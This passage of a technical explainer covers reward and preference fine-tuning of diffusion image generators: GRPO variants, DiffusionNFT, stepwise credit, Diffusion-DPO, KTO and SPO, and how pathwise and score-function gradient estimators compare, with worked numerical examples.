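Suppose t = 0.5, Δt = 0.1 and σ = 0.7. The deterministic step would lower the noise level from 0.50 to 0.40. The random step lowers it to about 0.35, then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. The variances of independent noise add, so the total noise level is √(0.35² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.41, close to the intended 0.40. The match becomes exact as the steps shrink toward zero. Both samplers then produce the same distribution of latents at every t, so a generator trained with the random sampler can use the deterministic one to make images for users.

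Liu and colleagues found that too little random noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images and brought the reward to zero. They also cut the number of steps used to generate each image during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The ten-step images had visible flaws, but better images still received higher rewards than worse ones.

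### Grading images against one another

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces PPO's critic with a comparison. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, the algorithm began as a way to align language models. For images, the generator makes a group of G images for the same prompt, and each image's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

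If four images have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean reward is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is √0.05 ≈ 0.224.

| Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

Training makes every denoising step that led to the last image more likely, with an advantage of 1.34, and every step that led to the first image less likely, with an advantage of −1.34.

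Because the formula removes the scale, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same advantages as rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. This is convenient for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero or unit. But trivial differences, or errors in the reward model, can then affect training as strongly as real differences in quality. If all the images in a group score the same, the group provides no training signal.

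DDPO's normalization by prompt uses much the same idea, but its batches of 256 images were drawn from a pool of as many as 398 prompts, so it had to compare each image with a running average from earlier rounds. Flow-GRPO makes 24 images per prompt and compares them with one another. It then uses the clipped objective and subtracts a KL penalty at each step.

### Results with GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, on three tasks. The first came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, color and position of objects. Its counting reward is

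$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{generated}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

so a picture of three giraffes earns 0.75 when the prompt requests four. The second task was to write given words on a sign. A text-recognition program reads the sign, and the reward falls with the number of letters that would need to change. If the sign should read "HELLO" and reads "HELO", one of five letters is missing and the reward is 0.8. The third reward was PickScore.

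GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, above the 84% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy in writing text rose from 59% to 92%, and the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. Some of the skill carried over to new cases. On 20 kinds of objects absent from training, GenEval accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before training.

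The KL penalty slowed training but did not lower the final GenEval score, which reached 95% with or without it. A separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When PickScore was the reward, image quality did not deteriorate without the penalty, but different starting noise began to produce nearly identical pictures.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) published a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, in the same month. It works with both older diffusion models and flow matching, and generates video as well as images. They reported that DDPO and DPOK became unstable beyond small sets of prompts (fewer than 100, for example), whereas they trained on more than 10,000. Black and colleagues had used up to 398 prompts, but all were about animals.

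DanceGRPO starts every image in a group from the same noise, so the differences within a group come only from the randomness of later steps. Video training became unstable when the starting noise differed. Xue and colleagues also left out the KL penalty because they saw little difference in performance without it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest caution, since the task score in their experiments did not show the damage from omitting the penalty.

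DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on HPS-v2.1, a later version of the Human Preference Score, from 0.239 to 0.365. FLUX's score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its GenEval accuracy fell from 66% to 56%. Xue and colleagues then added the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, as a second reward. They computed an advantage for each reward separately and added the two, so that neither reward's scale dominated. With both rewards, GenEval accuracy rose to 69%, but HPS-v2.1 reached only 0.343. On HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, the reward model's motion-quality score rose from 1.37 to 3.85. Human artists also preferred the tuned models' images and videos.

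Later methods keep much of this approach. *AdaGRPO* (2026), for example, still converts the deterministic sampler to a random one and normalizes rewards within a group.

### Training on the finished image instead

The random sampler has costs. It has to take simple, first-order steps, and training needs the latents along the path as well as the finished image. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways around it. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, went further and gave up policy gradients altogether. Their method works on the forward process, which adds noise to a finished image, and weights the ordinary denoising loss by the reward. One round goes as follows:

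1. Generate a group of images for a prompt with any sampler, and score them.
2. Subtract the group's average reward, divide by a scale factor, and convert the result to a number r between 0 and 1. An average image gets 0.5.
3. Mix a finished image with random noise ε at a random level t, exactly as in pretraining. The correct velocity is then v = ε − x₀.
4. Update the generator with the loss below.

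$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v_\theta^{+}-v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-}-v\|^2$$

$$v_\theta^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images, and β sets how strongly the reward changes the model. With β = 1, $v_\theta^{+}$ is the new prediction, and $v_\theta^{-}$ is the same distance from $v_{\text{old}}$ in the opposite direction.

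Suppose the old model predicts 0 for one number in the velocity, and the correct value for this image is 1. If the image is excellent (r = 1), the loss is lowest when the new prediction is also 1, so the generator learns to imitate the image. If r = 0, the loss is lowest when the new prediction's reflection across the old one equals 1. This puts the new prediction at −1, so the generator learns to avoid the image. For values of r between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 2r − 1, so an average image (r = 0.5) leaves the model unchanged.

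The second term is essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, the rewards collapsed almost immediately. Without this term, the method is close to the reward weighting of Lee and colleagues.

DiffusionNFT also doesn't use classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts at 24% on GenEval without guidance and 63% with it. DiffusionNFT raised the score without guidance to 98% in about 1,000 training iterations, while Flow-GRPO, which used guidance, took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Across four tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. They also trained one model on five rewards, and it reached 94% on GenEval and 91% on text.

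*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends this line of work to generators that predict an average velocity over part of the path instead of the velocity at a single point.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO all assign the same final reward to every step of a trajectory. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) criticizes this for assuming that each step contributed equally. For example, if early steps produce a good composition and late steps render a face badly, they all get the same advantage.

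Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, add that a trajectory can make an early mistake and correct it later. If the finished image scores well, the update reinforces the mistake too. The score-function gradient with a single final reward is still correct on average, so over enough trajectories, steps that lower the final reward end up with lower advantages. But the misplaced credit makes the gradient noisier and slows learning.

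Savani and colleagues address this by estimating the reward during denoising. From each noisy latent, they finish the image in five deterministic steps and score the result. Each denoising step is then credited with its gain, the amount by which it raised the estimated reward. Suppose the estimates along a short trajectory are 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The three steps between them have gains of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3, so training discourages the middle step even though the image turned out well. The gains add up to 0.5, the improvement from start to finish.

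With PickScore as the training reward and guidance on, the stepwise method reached 71% accuracy on GenEval, compared with 68% for Flow-GRPO and 63% for the untuned model. Most of the difference came from counting and position. Without guidance, both methods reached 60%. The stepwise method had a clearer advantage in speed, learning faster with every reward even after counting the time for the extra images. It also finished with a higher reward in three of four settings. This fits the view that giving every step equal credit mainly makes the gradient noisier.

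*DenseGRPO* (2026) also finishes the image from each step and rewards the gain, but it normalizes the gains separately at each step. Savani and colleagues tested that choice in their own method and found that it slowed learning. Early gains are usually the largest, and separate normalization inflates the small, noisy gains of the late steps to the same size. Savani and colleagues instead normalized all the gains in a group together.

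Skipping the late steps doesn't solve the problem. When Xue and colleagues trained a model on only the first 30% of steps, it learned much of what it needed but did worse than one trained on the whole trajectory.

### Any number can be a reward

ReFL needs a reward with a useful gradient at every pixel, and many sensible rewards don't have one. Changing one pixel slightly usually leaves the number of detected giraffes the same, so the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere. The number of wrong letters on a sign also changes only in whole steps. Policy gradients and DiffusionNFT can use both counts as rewards, along with JPEG file sizes and the judgments of a VLM whose internals the researchers can't access.

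An image generator can learn even from pass-or-fail scores. Xue and colleagues showed this by replacing each HPS-v2.1 score with 1 if it was above 0.28 and 0 otherwise. When a group contains both passing and failing images, the passing ones get positive advantages and the failing ones get negative advantages.

Human votes could also supply the scores directly, without a reward model, but people would have to rate many images. Fan and colleagues scored 20,000 images to train on a single prompt. At five seconds per image, one person would need about 28 hours to rate that many. *HERO* (2024), which builds on DDPO, therefore aims to use human feedback more efficiently. Most of the other experiments use a reward model or an automatic check, because either can score thousands of images without a person rating each one.

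## How can an image generator learn from human choices without a reward model?

ReFL and most policy-gradient experiments train a reward model on human choices, then use it to train the generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two stages by training the generator directly on the choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) for language models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their tests, it did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

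### From a reward to a probability ratio

The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high average reward with a KL penalty. With c for the prompt, x₀ for the image and p_ref for the frozen original model, the generator should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c,x_0)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x_0\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,e^{\,r(c,x_0)/\beta}$$

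The best generator multiplies the original probability of each image by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model can produce only two images for a prompt, each with probability 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the factors are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, so the best generator produces the first image 88% of the time and the second 12%.

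Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(c,x_0) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Nobody can compute Z(c), because it is a sum over every possible image. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(c) is the same for two images with the same prompt, so it cancels. In the example, 0.5 × [log(0.88/0.5) − log(0.12/0.5)] ≈ 1, which is the true difference in reward.

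Every generator therefore implies a reward of its own, β times the logarithm of how much more likely it makes an image than the original model did. Putting this implied reward into the loss for reward models gives the DPO loss, with w for the preferred image and l for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l\mid c)}\right)$$

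Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, there is a generator whose implied rewards differ from that function's only by a constant for each prompt. These constants don't change the predicted choices or which generator is best.

Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is large when the rejected output has the higher implied reward, and close to zero when the preferred output's implied reward is already higher by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

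### Replacing the image's probability with denoising errors

The DPO loss contains the probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model can't compute. Wallace, Dang and colleagues found a substitute in 2023 and named the method Diffusion-DPO. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, derive a more general loss by the same route, which has four steps:

1. Replace the probability of the image with the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product of the probabilities of single denoising steps.
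2. The loss now needs trajectories that end in the two stored images, and sampling those is impractical. Add random noise to the stored images instead, exactly as in pretraining. This is an approximation.
3. The logarithm of the product is a sum over all T steps, or T times an average. Move the average outside the function −log σ, so that each update can use one random noise level.
4. Each step has a Gaussian distribution, so its log-probability reduces to a squared error in the predicted noise.

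The third step relies on Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as −log σ, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. Suppose the function's input is 0 at one noise level and 2 at another. The function of the average input is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31, while the average of the function's values is (0.69 + 0.13)/2 ≈ 0.41. Training lowers the average of the function's values, which is an upper bound on the function of the average.

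Let $e_\theta^w$ be the trained model's squared error when it predicts the noise in the preferred image, $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ the frozen model's error on the same noisy image, and $e_\theta^l$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^l$ the errors on the rejected image. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-\kappa_t\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

The multiplier κ_t combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss is low when training has reduced the model's error more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. An update needs only two calls each to the trained and frozen networks, with no new images, decoder or reward model.

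Here is one pair with invented errors and κ_t = 500:

| Image | Frozen model's error | Trained model's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.200 | 0.198 | −0.002 |
| Rejected | 0.210 | 0.211 | +0.001 |

The bracket is −0.002 − 0.001 = −0.003, so the quantity inside σ is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. The next update lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one, with a weight of 1 − σ(1.5) ≈ 0.18. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the weight is 0.5. If the changes in the table had the opposite signs, the loss would be 1.70 and the weight 0.82.

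The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. If the error on the preferred image rose by 0.004 and the error on the rejected image rose by 0.007, the loss would again be 0.20, even though the model had become worse at denoising both. A small experiment by Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, suggests that letting both errors rise can do harm. They trained tiny diffusion models to generate points on a plane, with one cluster of desirable points and one of undesirable points. A loss shaped like Diffusion-DPO's drove the model away from the undesirable cluster so strongly that its points also missed the desirable one.

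Diffusion-DPO's published models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, trained on more than 800,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices by web app users. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* that training took 384 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 4,800 for SDXL. In their tests of SDXL, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.54 to 0.94, while a separate aesthetic score rose only from 5.95 to 6.02. GenEval accuracy rose from 53% to 60%, with the largest improvement in giving each object its own color, from 18% to 30%. Since the training used no object detector, the human choices must have carried some information about whether an image matched its prompt.

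### Applying a choice to single denoising steps

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, took another way around the missing probability. Their method, D3PO, treats each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO loss to one step at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}\right)$$

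These probabilities are easy to compute because the latents from generating both images are still available. Working step by step also saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimated that computing a gradient through a whole trajectory would take more than 100 GB.

People can compare only the finished images, so D3PO treats every step toward the preferred image as better than the corresponding step toward the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that give every move in a won game the same credit. In one experiment, they collected human choices between images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Raters then compared images from four models on 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's image 56% of the time, the image from reward-weighted training 19%, the original model's 15%, and the image from a model trained only to imitate the preferred images 11%.

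Liang and colleagues dispute the assumption that a person's choice between two images applies to every denoising step. In their example, for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", people prefer the picture with the better layout even though the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Later critics of giving every step equal credit in GRPO object on much the same grounds.

Their alternative, step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), creates a new pair at each denoising step:

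1. From the current noisy latent, draw four versions of the next one.
2. Score all four with a preference model trained on noisy images.
3. Apply the DPO loss to the best and the worst.
4. Continue from one of the four at random.

The four versions share a layout, so the comparison is mostly about details. The random choice in the last step was essential. When Liang and colleagues always continued from the best version, or always from the worst, the final ImageReward score was below −1.3, compared with 0.17 for the random choice and −0.16 for the untuned model.

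On SDXL, SPO raised the aesthetic score to 6.36. Ten people compared it with Diffusion-DPO on 300 prompts and chose SPO's image 58% of the time for visual appeal, but only 53% overall. Its GenEval accuracy was 55%, below Diffusion-DPO's 60%. A lower score is expected because SPO compares images with the same layout, and counting and position depend on layout. Including the time to train the preference model, SPO needed about 5% of Diffusion-DPO's GPU-hours.

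SPO, however, does use a learned scorer. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned PickScore on noisy versions of the Pick-a-Pic images, assuming that adding the same amount of noise to two images doesn't change which one people prefer. When they used the ordinary PickScore instead, the tuned image generator scored lower than the untuned one on three of four automatic measures and only slightly higher on the fourth, the aesthetic score.

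### Approval instead of comparison

Many websites collect likes and dislikes for single images, which DPO can't use because it needs pairs. Li and colleagues therefore adapted a method from language models, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Diffusion-KTO maximizes

$$\sigma\left(w\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\right]\right)$$

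where w is +1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The first term in the bracket is the implied reward of one denoising step. $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference point, estimated from how far the model has moved from the original on unrelated examples. A liked image should score above the reference point and a disliked one below it, so the reference point does the job that the second image does in DPO.

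The shape of the function also changes how much each example affects training. In DPO, the more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more weight that pair gets. The sigmoid in Diffusion-KTO is flat at both ends, so an image far on the wrong side of the reference point has little influence. This makes the method more tolerant of mistaken labels, but it can also learn too little from difficult examples.

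Li and colleagues used Diffusion-KTO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic after breaking up the pairs. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave about 238,000 liked and 691,000 disliked images. In a user study with 300 judgments in total, people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to the original model's 75% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. The second result is surprising because breaking up the pairs discards information. It may be due more to the loss function than to the labels. The labels came from comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with likes from a website, where people react to one image without seeing an alternative.

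### The trouble with stored pairs

According to *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026), most work on aligning diffusion models uses DPO with fixed datasets. These are convenient, but DPO assumes that the original model produced the preference pairs. For pairs from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommended first training the original model on the preferred outputs, which partly corrects the mismatch. Even pairs from the original model become outdated, as *SAIL* (2026) points out, because the generator changes during training while the dataset stays the same.

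A preference also doesn't measure absolute quality. If a person chose the better of two bad images, the loss still pulls the generator toward that image. This could make a new generator worse if it already produces better images than either one. A rejected image also reveals little about the new generator's faults if the image's own faults are ones that generator never produces.

Poor training images harm DPO less than they harm plain imitation. Hu and colleagues had SDXL generate training images in only ten denoising steps, which often made them poor. A model that imitated the best of these images beat the original SDXL in 29% of comparisons scored by PickScore. A model trained with DPO on pairs of these images won 82%, because it could still learn how to improve from the difference between a poor image and a worse one.

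Some researchers try to get more out of stored data. *Arena as Offline Reward* treats a dataset as a tournament between the generators that made its images. It estimates each generator's ability from its wins and losses, then uses these estimates to infer how strong each preference was. *FlowCPO* (2026) tests two kinds of stored pairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For the first kind, a frozen copy of the model generates 16 images per prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest automatic scores form a pair. The second kind is a set of about 10,000 human-labeled pairs of images from other models, such as FLUX. The first kind at least matches what the generator produces at the start of training.

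### Fresh pairs and automatic labels

New images need new labels, which people are slow to provide. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that training without a reward model avoids that model's errors, but a reward model can score images for new prompts and be reused for several rounds of training. Many DPO variants have therefore brought reward models back to label pairs. The generator then learns only which image scored higher, not by how much, and it doesn't receive the reward's gradient.

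In *Curriculum-DPO++*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) use a reward model to rank several images for each prompt. They train the generator on pairs from the whole ranking, starting with images ranked far apart and moving to closer ones. They also offer a version without a reward model, in which they hide part of the prompt from the generator and assume that the resulting image is worse than one made from the full prompt.

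Hu and colleagues compared the effect of training on newly generated image pairs with that of ordinary DPO on the stored human choices in Pick-a-Pic. For each prompt, the current version of the model being tuned, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated eight images. Five automatic scorers ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks became a pair. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the original according to each scorer.

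| Scorer | DPO, stored pairs | DPO, fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 73.3% | 77.4% |
| HPS v2 | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| ImageReward | 61.7% | 81.0% |
| Aesthetic score | 63.4% | 73.4% |

The model trained on fresh pairs scored higher on every measure, by 3 to 19 percentage points. But the five scorers that judged the results had also labeled the fresh pairs, while people had labeled the stored ones. That model was therefore trained on the same criteria used to test it, and no human judges checked the results, so the benefit of fresh pairs is probably smaller than the table suggests. A better experiment would have the same scorers relabel the stored images, so that only the source of the images differed.

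Hu and colleagues' method, Diff.-NPO, compares the generator with both the frozen original and its own previous version. It raised the win rate, measured with ImageReward, to 85.1%. Part of their motivation is that human preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Their experiments don't test whether Diff.-NPO handles circular preferences better, because an average rank always puts the eight images in a consistent order.

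For video, *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes a compromise that pairs a stored, human-labeled video with a new one from the current model. The new video counts as the loser if people liked the stored one and as the winner if they disliked it. This saves labeling, but the assumption that a new video is worse than a stored one people liked becomes less plausible as the model improves, since the new video may well be better.

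Preference pairs can also train generators that have no denoising trajectory. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) trains models that turn noise into an image in a single call, so there are no step probabilities to compare. For each prompt, the current model makes 24 images, and a reward model picks the better image in each of 12 random pairs. A separate network converts the images into numerical features, and training moves each image's features toward those of nearby winners and away from those of nearby losers. With HPSv3, a large VLM-based reward model, this took less than a third as much computation as backpropagating the reward.

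## Where does the gradient enter in each method, and what follows from that?

All the training methods described so far end by computing how the network's output depends on its weights, then changing the weights to move the output in a chosen direction. They differ in where that direction comes from. Reward backpropagation takes it from the gradient of the reward with respect to the image. A policy gradient combines the reward's value with the random noise that the sampler drew, and DPO uses denoising errors on stored images.

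### The gradients side by side

For reward backpropagation, the exact gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r(x_0,c)}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

The first factor contains one slope for every number in the finished latent. The second describes how each of those numbers depends on the weights, through all the denoising steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) presents direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT). The basic version of DRaFT backpropagates through the full sampling procedure, while ReFL backpropagates through only one step.

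A policy gradient multiplies the advantage A by the slope of the log-probability of each sampled step. Since each step is $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\varepsilon_t$, this becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[A\sum_{t}\frac{\varepsilon_t}{\sigma_t}\cdot\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

The advantage sets the size and sign of the update, while the noise $\varepsilon_t$ supplies the direction.

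The gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \kappa_t\,(1-\sigma(z))\,\big(\nabla_\theta e_\theta^w - \nabla_\theta e_\theta^l\big), \qquad \nabla_\theta e_\theta = 2\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\varepsilon\big)\cdot\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta}$$

where z is the quantity inside σ in the loss. The formula contains no separate reward. A person's choice determines only which image is w and which is l.

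| | Reward backpropagation | Policy gradient | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method differentiates | The reward model, the decoder and one or more denoising steps | The log-probability of each sampled step | The denoising errors on two stored images |
| What the reward must supply | A useful slope at the image | One number per image | Nothing beyond a recorded choice |
| New images during training | Yes | Yes, usually a group per prompt | Not required |
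| Activations in memory | Reward model, decoder and every step the gradient crosses | One denoising step at a time | One denoising call per image in the pair |
| Main source of error | Bias from shortcuts, and misleading slopes in the reward model | Random variation between samples | Stored images that don't match what the generator now produces |

DiffusionNFT combines features of two columns. Like DPO, it differentiates denoising errors, but it computes them on newly generated images and needs a reward value for each image.

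*Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, sorts reward-based methods by whether they use the reward model's gradient. Methods that use it get a slope for each of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent from one backward pass, while the others get a single score for the image. The slopes describe a differentiable neural stand-in for human preference, such as ImageReward, rather than the preference itself, which *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* points out is not differentiable.

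Obtaining the extra information takes memory. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to store the activations of a whole trajectory for generators as large as today's.

### A generator that produces one number

The distinction between using the reward's gradient and using its value is much older than diffusion models. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed et al. (2019) trace the score-function estimator, on which policy gradients depend, to 1960s work that included nuclear reactor design. The alternative is the pathwise estimator, often called the reparameterization trick in machine learning, which differentiates the reward with respect to the parameters through the random sample. Reward backpropagation through a complete trajectory is a pathwise estimator.

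A simple example is a generator that outputs one number, x = θ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise and θ is the only weight. The reward is −(x − 2)², so the best output is 2. The average reward is −(θ − 2)² − 1, and its slope at θ = 0 is 4. Training has to estimate this slope from samples because the formula for the average reward isn't available.

The pathwise estimator uses the slope of the reward at the sampled x. Since raising θ by a small amount raises x by the same amount, one sample gives

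$$r'(x)\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta} = -2(x-2)\cdot 1 = 4-2\varepsilon$$

The score-function estimator uses the reward's value multiplied by the slope of the log-probability, which here equals ε:

$$r(x)\cdot\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = -(\varepsilon-2)^2\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose the sampler draws ε = 0.5. The pathwise estimate is 3, close to the true slope of 4. The reward is −2.25, so the score-function estimate is −2.25 × 0.5 = −1.125, which has the wrong sign. Averaged over all draws, both estimators give exactly 4. Subtracting the mean reward, −5, from the reward changes the score-function estimate for this draw to (−2.25 + 5) × 0.5 = 1.375.

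| Estimator | Average | Variance of one sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Score-function | 4 | 87 | 544 |
| Score-function, mean reward subtracted | 4 | 42 | 263 |

Subtracting a constant leaves the average unchanged because the noise averages zero. The mean isn't quite the best constant (subtracting −7 would reduce the variance to 38), but no constant brings the variance near 4. A baseline may also depend on the current noisy latent without introducing bias. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic network to predict the final reward from each latent and subtracts that prediction. In the paper's comparison on an aesthetic reward, this method learned faster than DDPO and had less variable gradients.

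The difference in variance grows with the size of the output. Suppose the generator outputs D numbers, each with its own θ, and the total reward is the sum of their individual rewards. The pathwise variance for each θ is still 4, because the reward's slope with respect to one number doesn't depend on the others. The score-function estimator multiplies each number's noise by the total reward, most of which comes from the other numbers when D is large. Even after subtracting the mean reward, its variance for each θ is 42 + 18(D − 1), or about 295,000 for D = 16,384.

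This exaggerates the problem for a real network, where each weight affects many numbers at once, but the underlying reason still applies. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the pathwise gradient includes only the route by which a parameter affects the reward, while the score-function estimator also picks up variation from parts of the reward that the parameter doesn't affect.

### A small ripple with a steep slope

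With the smooth reward used in the example so far, the pathwise estimator looks better in every respect. Adding a ripple of 0.1·sin(50x) to that reward changes the score of any output by at most 0.1, which would hardly matter when comparing outputs. But the ripple's slope is 5·cos(50x), which varies between −5 and 5.

Suppose the sampler adds no noise, so that x = θ. At θ = 0, the smooth part of the reward has a slope of 4 and the ripple has a slope of 5, for a total of 9. At θ = 0.063, the slopes are 3.87 and −5, for a total of −1.13, so the update moves θ away from 2 even though the best output is close to 2.

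With the noise restored, x ranges over many ripples, and their positive and negative slopes cancel. Both estimators again average 4 at θ = 0, to far more decimal places than a computer normally stores. The ripple raises the pathwise variance from 4 to 16.5 but barely changes the score-function variance of 42, because the score-function estimator depends only on the reward's value. If the ripple were twice as fine, 0.1·sin(100x), the pathwise variance would rise to 54 and the score-function estimator would be more precise.

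This reversal agrees with the general theory. Mohamed and colleagues report that the square of the reward's steepest slope limits the pathwise variance, and that this limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The limit therefore guarantees low variance only for a smooth reward. In their tests with exponential and cosine functions, the same estimator could have the lowest variance for one function and the highest for a sharper one.

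Noise removes only ripples that are narrow compared with the noise's spread. The original ripple repeats every 0.126. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces the ripple's largest average slope from 5 to 0.22, but a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces it only to 4.4.

Image generators fall between these cases. Even a deterministic sampler starts from random noise, so a batch contains different images, and misleading slopes can partly cancel across them unless the reward model has the same fault on most images. ReFL also takes the slope at a single clean-image estimate, and this slope can be quite different from the average over all the finished images that the noisy latent could become. Policy gradients avoid following each local slope, but they are still vulnerable to reward hacking, as *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) acknowledges.

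Stepped rewards cause the opposite problem. If the reward is instead 1 when x is above 2 and 0 otherwise, then at θ = 0 about 2.3% of outputs score 1, and raising θ increases this share at a rate of 0.054 per unit. The score-function estimator correctly averages 0.054, but the pathwise estimator returns 0 for every sample, as it would for an object count. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* describes one remedy, LaSRO, which learns a differentiable surrogate for the stepped reward in the latent space, but the slopes then come from another approximation.

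### When do the two estimators agree?

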